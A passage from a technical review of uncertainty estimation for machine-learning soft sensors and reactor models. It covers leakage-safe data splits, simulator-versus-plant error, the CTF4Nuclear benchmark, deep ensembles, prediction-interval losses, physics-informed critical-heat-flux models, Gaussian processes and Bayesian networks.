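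*Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026), on environmental sensors, splits its data into seven-day blocks separated by 36-hour gaps and assigns each whole block to training, validation, calibration or testing, so every set can include data from across the year. The team set the gap to the shortest delay at which the correlation between the model's errors becomes indistinguishable from zero. For 10,000 readings, the 95% band around zero correlation is about ±0.02, and with $r = 0.95$ the correlation falls below 0.02 after 77 readings.

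Splitting by time can still put the same reading in two sets if a model takes a window of recent readings as its input, because windows on either side of a boundary can overlap. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) avoids this by first dividing the raw record into separate chunks, then cutting windows only within a chunk.

### The gap between simulator and plant

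Simulators can supply as many labelled cases as a developer has computing time to run, but the labels are the code's outputs. *Digital twin-based hybrid framework for steam generator clogging prognostics* (2026) describes a code from the French utility EDF that models the deposits that clog steam generators. One run takes about five hours, so the team built a surrogate and suggests using conformal prediction to put intervals around its output. If the calibration set consists of code runs, these intervals bound the surrogate's error relative to the code, not relative to the real steam generator.

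The loss of coverage is easy to calculate when both errors are independent and normal with zero mean. Suppose the surrogate's error relative to the code has a standard deviation of 3 °C, and the code's error relative to the plant has one of 4 °C. A 95% band calibrated on code runs has a half-width of 1.96 × 3 = 5.88 °C. The total error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$ °C, so the band's coverage of the plant value is

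$$P(|Z| \le 5.88/5) = P(|Z| \le 1.176) \approx 0.76$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. A true 95% band needs a half-width of 9.8 °C. For the illustrative sensor at 541 °C, the one-sided 95% upper bound moves from 545.9 °C to 549.2 °C, which leaves less than 1 °C below the limit.

Making the surrogate more accurate relative to the code lowers the band's coverage of plant values. If more code runs cut the standard deviation of the surrogate's error to 0.5 °C, the band calibrated on the code shrinks to ±0.98 °C and covers the plant value only 19% of the time. If the code's error is instead a constant bias, always 4 °C low, and the surrogate's error again has a standard deviation of 3 °C, the original ±5.88 °C band covers 73% of plant values, and nearly all the values it misses are hotter than its upper limit.

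In *Constrained Sensing and Reliable State Estimation with Shallow Recurrent Decoders* (2025), Riva, Introini and colleagues trained networks on a flow simulation of a 250 kW research reactor in Pavia, Italy, as it heated up. The networks reconstructed the whole temperature and flow field from a few thermometers. Average errors on simulated test data were below 3%, but the test was lenient because the team drew the test snapshots at random from the same simulated transient as the training data, where snapshots are 36 seconds apart.

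Comparison with real thermometers in two channels, Hole 3 and Hole 9, was a harder test. The simulation differed from them by 1.6 °C and 2.2 °C (root mean square), far more than the thermometers' stated uncertainty of 0.1 °C. When the networks received real readings from Hole 9, their error there was 1.0 °C, so live data corrected part of the simulation's error. But at the top two positions in Hole 3, the networks' error was 3.9 °C, about twice that of the simulation. The simulation leaves out the pool above the core, from which cold water flows back in, so the training data contained no examples of that effect.

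*From Models To Experiments* (2025) applies the same type of network to DYNASTY, a heated loop in Milan in which buoyancy circulates the fluid. With real thermocouple readings as input, the combined networks had a mean relative error of 0.06, compared with 0.098 for the code. But in one heating arrangement, the measured flow oscillated strongly after 80 and 120 minutes while the temperatures changed much less, and the networks missed the oscillations.

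To get an interval for the plant, engineers need measurements from the plant or from relevant experiments. *Application of the Modular Bayesian Approach for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) fits one statistical model to a reactor code and another to the difference between the code and experiments. The team used 20 of 74 test cases for the code's model and separate cases for the difference. Any tuned code should also be tested on separate measurements, because its error on the measurements used to tune it understates its error elsewhere. Riva and colleagues recommend dividing a plant's real sensors too, using some to supply the model and the rest to check its estimates.

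### Errors in the reference values

Even labels from the plant may be estimates. Oktavian and colleagues took their "true" criticality values from a core simulator supplied with daily operating data, so their test measures agreement with that simulator. Published experiments also have inconsistencies. *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* (2025) collects critical-heat-flux tests on unevenly heated channels. The sources define the reported heat flux in different ways, so the team had to record each source's convention and convert the data to a common one.

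Random error in reference measurements makes a prediction interval appear to cover the true value less often than it does. Suppose a soft sensor for sulphur in diesel and the laboratory assay have independent errors, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8 parts per million (ppm) respectively. The differences between their results then have a standard deviation of 1.0 ppm. If the errors are normal, a band of ±1.96 ppm around the sensor's prediction covers 95% of laboratory results but about 99.9% of true values. The laboratory can estimate the standard deviation of its own error by analysing some samples twice. The developer can then subtract the assay's error variance from the variance of the differences to recover the sensor's 0.6 ppm.

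A constant laboratory error is harder to detect. If every assay reads 1 ppm low, the model learns to predict 1 ppm low, and the calibration and test results do not reveal the error. Detecting it requires an independent reference, such as a certified sample or another laboratory, just as it does for a thermocouple with a constant offset.

### Few labels, and late ones

A laboratory that analyses one sample a day produces 365 labels a year, which must be divided among training, calibration and testing. The instruments log a row every minute, but copying each label onto the day's 1,440 rows adds no information. Interpolated labels can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In a fuel-cell test by Kobayashi and colleagues, only 81 of the temperature map's 324 points were measured and the rest were interpolated, and every method reproduced the map easily.

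Laboratory delays also limit which inputs the test can use. If a soft sensor uses the latest laboratory value and an assay takes six hours, the test has to supply the latest result that had arrived by the time of each prediction. Using the latest sample drawn would give the model up to six hours of information that it won't have in service. If operators take samples mainly when the plant is steady, the labels mainly describe steady running, however many there are.

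Experimental data can be equally scarce. *Development and Deployment of Hybrid ML Models for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025), which studied ring-shaped channels, had so few measurements that the team kept only 29 for testing. Even if a bound covered all 29, a developer could claim 95% coverage with only 77% confidence. Holding back more measurements would have weakened the model, so the practical remedy is to run more experiments or make a more modest claim.

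### Accidents and transients

Rare events provide the fewest independent cases. *Data-Driven Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification of PWR Crud-Induced Power Shift* (2024) studies deposits on fuel rods that distort the power distribution in a pressurised-water reactor. The plant supplied data from three fuel cycles, and the deposits had significantly affected only one. The working dataset had up to 2,352 rows, because it covered 49 fuel assemblies at 24 times in each of two cycles. All the significantly affected rows come from one episode, so no split of this dataset can test how well the model would handle a second episode.

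Developers have to rely on simulators and test rigs for accident data. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) tested a reactor control system on accident scenarios inside and outside the training range, varying how far and how fast the coolant pumps slowed down. Such tests show how quickly errors grow beyond the training data, but they don't address differences between the simulator and the real plant. A 95/95 bound for a class of transients would also require 59 independent transients from that class.

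### CTF4Nuclear

Most developers choose their own test data. *CTF4Nuclear* (Price, Riva and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encourages optimistic reporting, because anyone who holds both the training and test data can retrain until the result looks good. Its benchmark, released in May 2026, keeps the test set secret. An independent referee scores the entries and publishes the results on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests.

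The benchmark covers five systems: a molten-salt reactor, a microreactor cooled by heat pipes, liquid-metal flow in a magnetic field (for fusion reactors), the Pavia research reactor and the DYNASTY loop. Nearly all the data are simulated, including those for the Pavia reactor, though DYNASTY adds some real measurements. A high score will therefore mostly show that a method can reproduce the output of a simulation code.

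Twelve scores measure performance on forecasting, noisy data, limited data, and operating parameters outside the training set. Each runs from −100 to 100, and predicting zero everywhere scores 0. The first results cover only the molten-salt reactor. PyKoopman, which approximates the system's behaviour with linear dynamics, had the highest average score, 70.97. Repeating the last observed state came second with 62.67, ahead of every neural network.

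The ranking depends heavily on how the benchmark scores failures. Reservoir computing, which trains only the output layer of a fixed random network, averaged 57.22 because it failed two tasks and received −100 for each. On the other ten it averaged 88.7, compared with 69.3 for PyKoopman. On the two tasks with new operating parameters, PyKoopman scored about 43, while repeating the last state scored above 90.

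Price and colleagues also define a task much closer to soft sensing, reconstructing the whole state from a few sensors, but they have not yet published results for it. The benchmark scores the error of single predictions and, for long forecasts, how well their frequency spectrum matches the true one. It does not score uncertainty on any task, so a method can enter without an error band, and one that supplied a band with 50% coverage would lose no points. If the organisers asked entrants to submit intervals, they could also use the secret test set to measure coverage and interval width.

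## Ensembles and networks that predict their own spread

A neural network for a soft sensor usually has one output, the estimate, and training adjusts its weights until the squared errors are small. This gives no error band. A simple way to get one is to add a second output for the variance of the true value around the estimate. The training data contain no measured variances, but the network can learn them from the typical size of its errors at similar inputs.

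The developer trains both outputs together by minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the training data are under the predicted normal distributions:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\log \sigma^2(x_i)}{2} + \frac{\big(y_i-\mu(x_i)\big)^2}{2\,\sigma^2(x_i)}\right]$$

Here $\mu(x_i)$ is the predicted mean, $\sigma^2(x_i)$ the predicted variance and $y_i$ the true value. The squared-error term penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted variance, and the logarithm penalises large variances. If the error is 3 °C, a predicted standard deviation of 3 °C gives the lowest loss, 1.6. Predicting 9 °C gives 2.3 and predicting 1 °C gives 4.5, so a standard deviation three times too small raises the loss more than one three times too large.

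The predicted variance covers only data uncertainty, and it often underestimates even that because the network fits it to training errors. In conditions outside the training data, nothing constrains the variance output.

### Inflated variance where the mean is hard to fit

Training on this loss can also make the estimate itself worse. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and almost no noise (a standard deviation of 0.01). After ten million updates, the network still hadn't fitted part of the wave and had predicted a wide uncertainty band there. The same network trained on squared error found the best fit within 100,000 updates.

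The cause is the strength with which each example pulls on the predicted mean during training. Under the likelihood loss, the pull is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the network has errors of 1 °C in an easy region, where it predicts a variance of 1, and errors of 10 °C in a harder region, where it predicts a variance of 100. Each example's pull on the predicted mean is its error divided by the variance, which is 1 in the easy region and 0.1 in the hard one. Under squared error, the hard example would have ten times the pull of the easy one. As the fit in the easy region improves, the predicted variance there shrinks and the pull of its examples grows, so the hard region has less and less influence on training.

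This is reasonable if the hard region is noisy. If the region is complicated but not noisy, the network's predicted data uncertainty includes error that a better fit would remove, and an engineer may wrongly conclude that the plant is erratic there. In a test on sliding objects, Seitzer and colleagues found that the neglected examples were the most important ones, because they captured the physical interactions. For a soft sensor, the neglected examples could come from a start-up or a change of boiling regime. A developer can check by training a second network on squared error. If its errors on held-out data are much smaller than the first network's predicted standard deviation in some region, the predicted variance there is too large.

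As a remedy, Seitzer and colleagues propose multiplying each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, treating that factor as a constant when computing the pull. The pull on the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the original loss, and $\beta=1$ trains the mean as squared error would. They found that $\beta=0.5$ generally gave the best compromise. In the example above, this value gives both regions a pull of 1.

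### Deep ensembles

One network can't show how much its estimate depends on the random start of training. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several and comparing them:

1. Build a network that outputs a mean and a variance, and train it on the likelihood loss.
2. Repeat with new random starting weights and a new random order of examples, until there are $M$ networks.
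3. For each new input, collect the $M$ means and $M$ variances.
4. Combine them into one mean and one variance.

They also tried adding slightly perturbed examples to the training data, which helped on some datasets but wasn't essential. Each network, or member, trains on all the data. A common alternative, the bootstrap, gives each member a random sample drawn with replacement, which contains on average only 63% of the distinct examples. In their experiments, the bootstrap made the results worse.

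The combined mean and variance are

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

The average of the predicted variances represents data uncertainty, and the variance of the means represents model uncertainty.

Suppose five members of the illustrative sensor predict 539, 540, 541, 542 and 543 °C, each with a data variance of 7. The mean prediction is 541 °C, and the variance of the predictions around it is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2. The total variance is 7 + 2 = 9, so the standard deviation is 3 °C and the Gaussian 95% band is 541 ± 5.9 °C. The upper end of the band, 546.9 °C, is about 3 °C below the limit.

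In an unfamiliar condition, the members might instead predict 529, 535, 541, 547 and 553 °C. The estimate and the data variance are unchanged, but the variance of the means rises to 72. The band widens to 541 ± 17.4 °C and extends well past the 550 °C limit.

Some developers train networks on squared error and use only the variance of their means. For the original five predictions, that gives a band of ±2.8 °C. If the total standard deviation is 3 °C, the band covers only 64% of true values. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this shortcut on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve and found it worse than using networks that also predict a variance.

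The Gaussian band is an approximation too, because a mixture of normal distributions needn't be normal. If half the members predict about 530 °C and half about 552 °C, the combined mean is about 541 °C, which no member predicts. An engineer should look at the individual predictions before acting on the band.

### Training the bounds directly

A network can avoid the normal assumption by outputting the lower and upper bounds themselves. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, derived a "quality-driven" loss that rewards intervals for being narrow as long as enough of them contain the true value:

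$$L_{QD} = W + \lambda\,\frac{n}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\,\max\big(0,\;(1-\alpha)-c\big)^2$$

$W$ is the average width of the intervals that contain their true value, $c$ is the coverage in a batch of $n$ training examples, and $\lambda$ weights coverage against width. For a 95% target and a batch of 100, coverage of 94% adds a penalty of $0.21\lambda$, and coverage of 90% adds $5.3\lambda$. Coverage above 95% adds no penalty, so training then only narrows the intervals.

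$W$ leaves out intervals that miss, since narrowing those would reduce the loss without improving anything. An earlier loss of this kind multiplied width by the coverage penalty, so intervals of zero width gave the lowest possible loss, and networks occasionally converged on them. Pearce and colleagues also replaced the count of hits with a steep but continuous function. With the raw count, ordinary gradient training would respond only to the width, because a tiny change in a bound usually leaves the coverage unchanged.

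The bounds can be asymmetric, which suits skewed errors. The original loss does not train a central estimate, but *PIVEN* (2020) describes a later version that does. Cazzola and colleagues, who were the first to apply the loss to critical heat flux, also add a central estimate. A single network omits model uncertainty, so Pearce and colleagues trained ensembles of these networks. On ten benchmark datasets, their intervals were about 10% narrower than those of deep ensembles, and their coverage was closer to the target.

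However, the loss targets coverage only on average, and the narrowest intervals that reach the target miss more often where the noise is large. Suppose the noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 °C in half of all cases and 3 °C in the other half. The narrowest intervals with 95% coverage overall cover about 98% of the low-noise cases and 92% of the high-noise cases. The loss also computes coverage on the training examples, so the developer has to measure it again on separate data.

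### Correcting a physical formula with an ensemble

Engineers already have formulas for many plant quantities, and a network can learn to correct one instead of starting from nothing. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, did this for dryout with two established correlations, Biasi and Bowring. The network predicts the residual, the difference between the measured flux and the correlation's value:

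$$\hat y = y_{\text{correlation}}(x) + \hat r(x)$$

The team took the dryout cases from the public tube database and kept those for which both the Biasi and Bowring correlations are valid. On these data, the mean absolute errors were 6.9% for Biasi and 6.8% for Bowring. They then trained 20 networks that differed only in their random seeds, once with 7,350 measurements and once with nine. The "spread" in this table is the average standard deviation of the 20 predictions, as a percentage of the predicted flux.

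| Model | Error, 7,350 points | Spread, 7,350 points | Error, 9 points | Spread, 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks alone | 1.95% | 1.54% | 35.4% | 23.5% |
| Biasi plus networks | 1.85% | 1.30% | 6.08% | 1.93% |
| Bowring plus networks | 1.88% | 1.28% | 6.35% | 2.67% |

The correlations barely improved accuracy when data were plentiful, but they prevented a large loss of accuracy when the networks had only nine training points. Most of that benefit came from the correlations themselves, since the networks reduced the Biasi correlation's error by less than one percentage point. The nine-point case also relied on about 900 further measurements, which the team used as a validation set to choose the network's design. The team split the data at random, so errors on a new experiment would probably be larger.

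To check the error bands, Furlong and colleagues divided each error by the predicted standard deviation and compared the cumulative distribution of the results with a standard normal distribution. Perfect agreement gives a diagonal line, and the area between the actual curve and the diagonal measures miscalibration. With 7,350 points, the areas were 0.068 for the networks alone, 0.077 for the Biasi hybrid and 0.082 for the Bowring hybrid, which the team considered good. With nine points, they rose to 0.113, 0.188 and 0.135.

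The two hybrids were overconfident in the nine-point case. The Biasi ensemble's members typically differed by 1.9%, while their average was wrong by 6.1%. If the errors were normal and the spread were the same everywhere, a nominal 95% band would cover only about 38% of the measurements. The same rough calculation gives 73% for the Biasi hybrid with 7,350 points, so "well calibrated" may be too strong a description there too. One reason is that the team trained the networks on squared error, so the bands include model uncertainty but not measurement noise.

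Furlong and colleagues describe the networks alone as underconfident with nine points because their curve lies above the diagonal throughout. But if the curve plots signed errors, it can also lie above the diagonal because most of the errors have the same sign. The mean spread of 23.5% is smaller than the mean error of 35.4%, which doesn't suggest that the bands are too wide.

The team also tried Bayesian networks, which had somewhat larger errors but better calibration when data were plentiful, and deep Gaussian processes, which did worse on nearly every measure. They preferred the Biasi ensemble for its accuracy and small spread. That preference is debatable for a safety limit, because a small spread is an advantage only if the band still covers the true value.

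### Two ways of adding the physics

Pedroni (2025), in *Ensembles of physics-enhanced neural networks for the prediction of critical heat flux*, compared residual correction with another approach, in which the physical model enters the training loss:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{data}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{physics}}$$

$L_{\text{data}}$ is the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and the measurements, and $L_{\text{physics}}$ is the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and those of the physical model. The study used the whole tube database and two reference models: the standard lookup table, with a mean absolute error of 19.8%, and Liu's model of how the thin liquid layer at the wall evaporates, with 21.6%. The table below gives the mean absolute error on test data.

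| Training points | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 17,205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks alone | 90.0% | 25.7% | 22.9% | 12.3% | 7.7% |
| Correcting the lookup table | 32.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 8.6% | 3.9% |
| Correcting Liu's model | 20.7% | 11.9% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Lookup table in the loss | 19.3% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

With ten points, putting the lookup table in the loss gave the lowest error, but the result was almost the same as using the table alone. With 1,000 points or more, the best weight for the physics was zero, which leaves an ordinary network. Residual correction helped at every size. Liu's model was the better starting point even though its mean error was slightly larger. Pedroni suggests this is because its errors are more systematic, which leaves the network more to learn.

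The results for the lookup table probably overstate its accuracy, because its makers built it from largely the same measurements. Furlong and colleagues excluded it from their study for that reason. The choice of inputs also mattered about as much as the physics. All the networks in the table above use the steam content at the outlet as an input. When Pedroni replaced it with the inlet temperature, the error of the networks alone fell from 7.7% to 3.5%. Pedroni still kept the outlet value, because inlet conditions determine the local state only through a simple heat balance, which can fail when coolant flows between channels in a fuel bundle.

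For the error bands, Pedroni drew 100 bootstrap samples of the data and trained 20 networks on each, with different starting weights. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the 2,000 predictions. The bootstrap samples show how the estimate depends on which measurements happened to be available, and the starting weights show how it depends on training.

The best models covered slightly more than 95% of measurements, and their intervals averaged at most 3.1% of the database's range in width. This is weaker evidence for the models trained on 17,205 points, because the study defines coverage over the whole database, including the points used to build them. The result is more convincing for the hybrid that used only 1,000 training points to correct Liu's model, since about 95% of the database was not used to build it.

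Prediction intervals from ordinary networks trained on 50, 100 or 1,000 points had less than 95% coverage. With ten points, coverage reached 98.6%, but only because the average interval spanned 61% of the database's range. Networks trained with physics in the loss also exceeded 95% coverage with very few points, and their intervals spanned about half the range.

### When the members agree and are wrong

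Adding the variance of the members' means to the data variance assumes that the truth lies about as far from the ensemble's average as a typical member does. The argument for this is that the training data force the members to agree where examples are plentiful and let them diverge elsewhere, so disagreement should indicate too little data.

Experiments partly support it. In *Deep Ensemble Algorithm for CHF Prediction under Uniform/Nonuniform Axial Profile Conditions*, Yoon and Kim (2025) trained 20 networks on 20,000 critical-heat-flux measurements, using the corrected loss of Seitzer and colleagues. Where there were measurements, most of the predicted uncertainty was data uncertainty. In the gaps, the total grew and was mostly model uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and found that its predictions were much less confident on letters. But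 the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like the digit 1.

That exception shows the weakness of the argument. We can write each member's prediction as

$$\mu_m(x) = f(x) + b(x) + e_m(x)$$

where $f$ is the true function, $b$ is an error that all members share and $e_m$ is the member's own deviation. Averaging reduces the individual deviations, and the spread measures them, but neither has any effect on $b$. Pearce and colleagues observe that work on network uncertainty generally ignores the part of the error that comes from a model being unable to represent the true function. The usual justification is that a large network can represent almost anything. That is reasonable where data are plentiful, but it doesn't help where the data themselves are wrong or missing.

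In the nine-point Biasi hybrid, all 20 members start from the same correlation and the same nine measurements, so they inherit the same errors. A shared error can also enter after the networks have made their predictions. Yoon and Kim apply a standard correction factor to the ensemble's output to make predictions for unevenly heated tubes, and the results are systematically too low, which is the safe direction. The spread doesn't show this bias because every member gets the same correction.

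The illustrative sensor would have the same problem if a faulty reference thermometer had made every training label 4 °C too low. All five members would then predict 4 °C too low, but their predictions would still run from 539 to 543 °C and the band would still be 541 ± 5.9 °C. The chance that the coolant is hotter than the band's upper end would rise from 2.5% to about 27%.

Disagreement among the members is therefore a good reason to distrust an estimate, but their agreement is only weak evidence that it is accurate. Training more members from different random seeds doesn't change this, because the seeds vary only $e_m$. Developers can expose some shared errors by varying the network design, the underlying physical model, the choice of input instruments or the training experiments across members. The models in the international critical-heat-flux exercise were in effect such an ensemble,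 but they shared one database, so an error in its measurements could have affected them all.

### Cost and the number of members

An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ times the training and memory of one, though the training can run in parallel. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five members by default. In their largest test, on photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, and only to 18.7% with ten.

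Those figures support using small ensembles for accuracy, but estimating the spread takes more members than estimating the mean. The variance of five predictions is only a rough estimate of the variance of a very large ensemble. Dividing by $M$ also biases it low, so dividing by $M-1$ is better for small ensembles. For the illustrative sensor, this gives a variance of 2.5 instead of 2. If the members' predictions are normally distributed, the 95% confidence range for that variance runs from 0.9 to 20.6. The sensor's half-width could then be anywhere from 5.5 °C to 10.3 °C, and the wider band crosses the 550 °C limit. With 20 members and the same measured variance, the half-width would be between 5.7 °C and 6.9 °C.

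An ensemble of 20 members, the number that both Furlong and colleagues and Yoon and Kim used, is therefore a sensible choice for a small plant model. It runs quickly, since 20 networks like the reactor-channel one of Kobayashi and colleagues would take less than 20 milliseconds, even one after another. Reading a 95% interval directly from percentiles, as Pedroni does, requires hundreds of members or more, because the 2.5th percentile of 20 predictions is practically the lowest one.

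If memory is limited, a developer can train one network to reproduce the ensemble's output, or use Monte Carlo dropout, which approximates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of a single network.

An ensemble needs a rule for excluding failed training runs, preferably one fixed in advance. Pedroni discards any prediction that lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the predictions) beyond the quartiles. This removes only about 0.7% of normally distributed predictions. But in an unfamiliar condition, a few outlying members may be the only sign of trouble, and discarding their predictions would narrow the band there. Rejecting a member for poor performance on validation data, before it goes into service, is safer than dropping its individual predictions afterwards.

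## Gaussian processes, Bayesian networks and dropout

An ensemble shows model uncertainty through the spread of its members' predictions. Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over the functions that might describe the plant (the prior). They use the training data to shift probability towards the functions that fit, and the spread of the resulting distribution (the posterior) is the model uncertainty. This calculation is exact for a Gaussian process with a fixed set-up, but developers have to approximate it for a neural network.

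### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs. Wu and colleagues trace the method to geologists in the 1950s, who used it to predict where minerals lay from a limited number of sampled sites. The developer chooses a kernel, a function that gives the covariance between the outputs at any two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

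$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\Big(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\Big)$$

Here $s$ is the typical distance of the function from its assumed average $m$. The length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs must be before their outputs are nearly unrelated.

Given $n$ training examples with outputs $y$, the prediction at a new input $x_*$ follows a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

$$\mu(x_*) = m + k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}(y-m)$$

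$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_*$$

$K$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of covariances among the training inputs, $k_*$ is the vector of covariances between the new input and each training input, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. The variance $\sigma^2(x_*)$ represents model uncertainty and $\sigma_n^2$ represents data uncertainty, so a prediction interval must be based on their sum.

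Suppose the illustrative sensor had core power as its only input and two training readings, 537 °C at 90% power and 543 °C at 100%. Let $m$ be 530 °C, $s$ 10 °C, $\ell$ 10 percentage points of power, and the noise standard deviation 2 °C. The covariance between the two readings is $100\,e^{-0.5} = 60.7$, and each has a covariance of 88.2 with the temperature at 95% power. By symmetry, both readings get the weight 88.2/(104 + 60.7) = 0.536. The estimate at 95% power is 530 + 0.536 × (7 + 13) = 540.7 °C. The model variance is 100 − 2 × 0.536 × 88.2 = 5.4, and adding the noise variance of 4 gives a 95% interval of 541 ± 6 °C.

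At 70% power, far from both readings, the interval is 530 ± 20 °C. The interval has widened, as it should. But the estimate has returned to the assumed average, even though the two readings suggest that temperature falls with power. Using a physical formula for $m$ avoids this problem.

### What the band depends on

The variance formula doesn't contain the measured outputs. With the same settings, readings of 537 °C and 563 °C would have given the same ±6 °C. The width depends on where the training inputs lie, on the kernel and on the noise variance. This table repeats the calculation with other length scales:

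| Length scale (points of power) | Estimate at 95% power | Estimate at 70% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 540 ± 12.6 °C | 530 ± 20.0 °C |
| 10 | 541 ± 6.0 °C | 530 ± 19.8 °C |
| 20 | 540 ± 4.9 °C | 529 ± 14.7 °C |

With the shortest length scale, the band at 95% power crosses the 550 °C limit. With the other two it stays below.

Developers usually let the data choose these settings by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training outputs under the model:

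$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12 (y-m)^\top A^{-1}(y-m) - \tfrac12\log|A| - \tfrac n2\log 2\pi, \qquad A = K+\sigma_n^2 I$$

The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises kernels flexible enough to fit almost anything. With few data, the evidence for one choice over another is weak. In the example, the readings are only 1.6 times as probable with a length scale of 20 as with one of 5, yet at 95% power the shorter scale gives a band more than twice as wide. An interval calculated from only the best-fitting value leaves out this uncertainty.

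The kernel also determines how smooth the function can be. Wu and colleagues note that the method assumes a continuous, smooth response, which they consider true of most computer models. This assumption may fail when the boiling regime changes or a valve reaches its stop. A Gaussian process smooths over such abrupt changes, and its uncertainty band may not widen there.

Computing time is the main practical limit. Solving the equations takes time proportional to $n^3$, and fitting the kernel requires solving them repeatedly. With all 24,579 measurements in the public critical-heat-flux database, the matrix has about 600 million entries and needs nearly 5 gigabytes of memory. Each solution takes about 40,000 times as much work as with 720 examples. Approximate methods need less computation, but the exact method is best suited to a few thousand examples or fewer.

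### Soft sensors with few labels

Soft sensors often have few enough laboratory results to use an exact Gaussian process. *Automated feature-region selection for soft-sensor development from spectral-like measurements* uses a Gaussian process in a soft sensor for processes such as biomanufacturing, where online glucose estimates could help control feeding. It cites the scarcity of good data as one reason for this choice. The method first selects useful regions of the spectrum, which matters because irrelevant wavelengths would otherwise contribute to the distance the Gaussian process uses to compare samples. The paper doesn't compare Gaussian processes with other regression models, so it isn't evidence that they perform better.

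Semiconductor makers call their soft sensors "virtual metrology". *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) predicts the gain of a light-sensing component from its production recipe settings. It converts the predicted standard deviation into "trust tiers" that show how far engineers can rely on each estimate. It also cites a 2025 online method that starts with very few measurements and uses the predicted uncertainty to select where to take more. A chemical plant could similarly take a laboratory sample when the uncertainty band becomes wide.

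The phototransistor study also compares how well the model interpolates between known points with how well it predicts a production run left out of training. It attributes the gap to variation between runs, which the recipe settings don't explain. Suppose parts within a run vary with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and run averages vary with a standard deviation of 2 units. If all the training parts for a recipe came from one run, a band of about ±2 units would cover only about half the parts from the next run. The band would stay narrow because the new parts have the same recipe as the old ones, so their distance from the training data is zero.

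### Bayesian neural networks

An ordinary neural network has one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each, and training updates a prior distribution $p(w)$ with the data $D$. A prediction averages over all the weights that remain plausible:

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D) = \int p(y_*\mid x_*,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

In *Functional PCA and Deep Neural Networks-based Bayesian Inverse Uncertainty Quantification*, Xie, Yaseen and Wu (2023) describe this average as equivalent to an ensemble of infinitely many networks. With thousands of weights, nobody can compute the integral exactly. Variational inference replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$, usually a separate normal distribution for each weight, and training adjusts the means and variances to minimise

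$$L(q) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The first term keeps the weights close to the prior, and the second rewards fitting the data. With more examples, the second term grows and the first does not, so $q$ concentrates on weights that fit the data. To make a prediction, the developer draws many sets of weights from $q$ and runs the network with each.

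Treating the weights as independent can make the predicted uncertainty too small or too large. Suppose two weights have equal variances and a posterior correlation of 0.9. The best-fitting pair of independent normal distributions has standard deviations only 44% as large as the true ones. The standard deviation of a prediction is then only 32% as large as it should be if the prediction depends on the sum of the weights, and 38% too large if it depends on their difference. The prior is also hard to judge, because an engineer may know how much a temperature can vary but not how much a network's weights can.

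Bayesian networks can reach the intended coverage. Mondal and Sharma (2026), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Critical Heat Flux*, trained one on 80% of the public tube database, and its 95% intervals contained 94.7% of the remaining measurements. NGBoost, a method that builds probability distributions from many small models, reached 93.9%. If the roughly 4,900 test measurements were independent, the standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points, so the Bayesian network's coverage would be consistent with 95% and NGBoost's would show a small but real shortfall. Both coverage figures are marginal, meaning they cover the test set as a whole and not each boiling regime. On another unseen dataset, the Bayesian network predicted better than the standard lookup table, but NGBoost did not.

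### Monte Carlo dropout and the dispute over it

Dropout was originally a way to prevent overfitting. At each training step, the algorithm switches off a random selection of neurons, so the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. All the neurons are normally on during prediction, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching some off at random. It runs the same input many times and uses the spread of the results as an error band. The method needs only one trained network and almost no new code, which explains much of its popularity.

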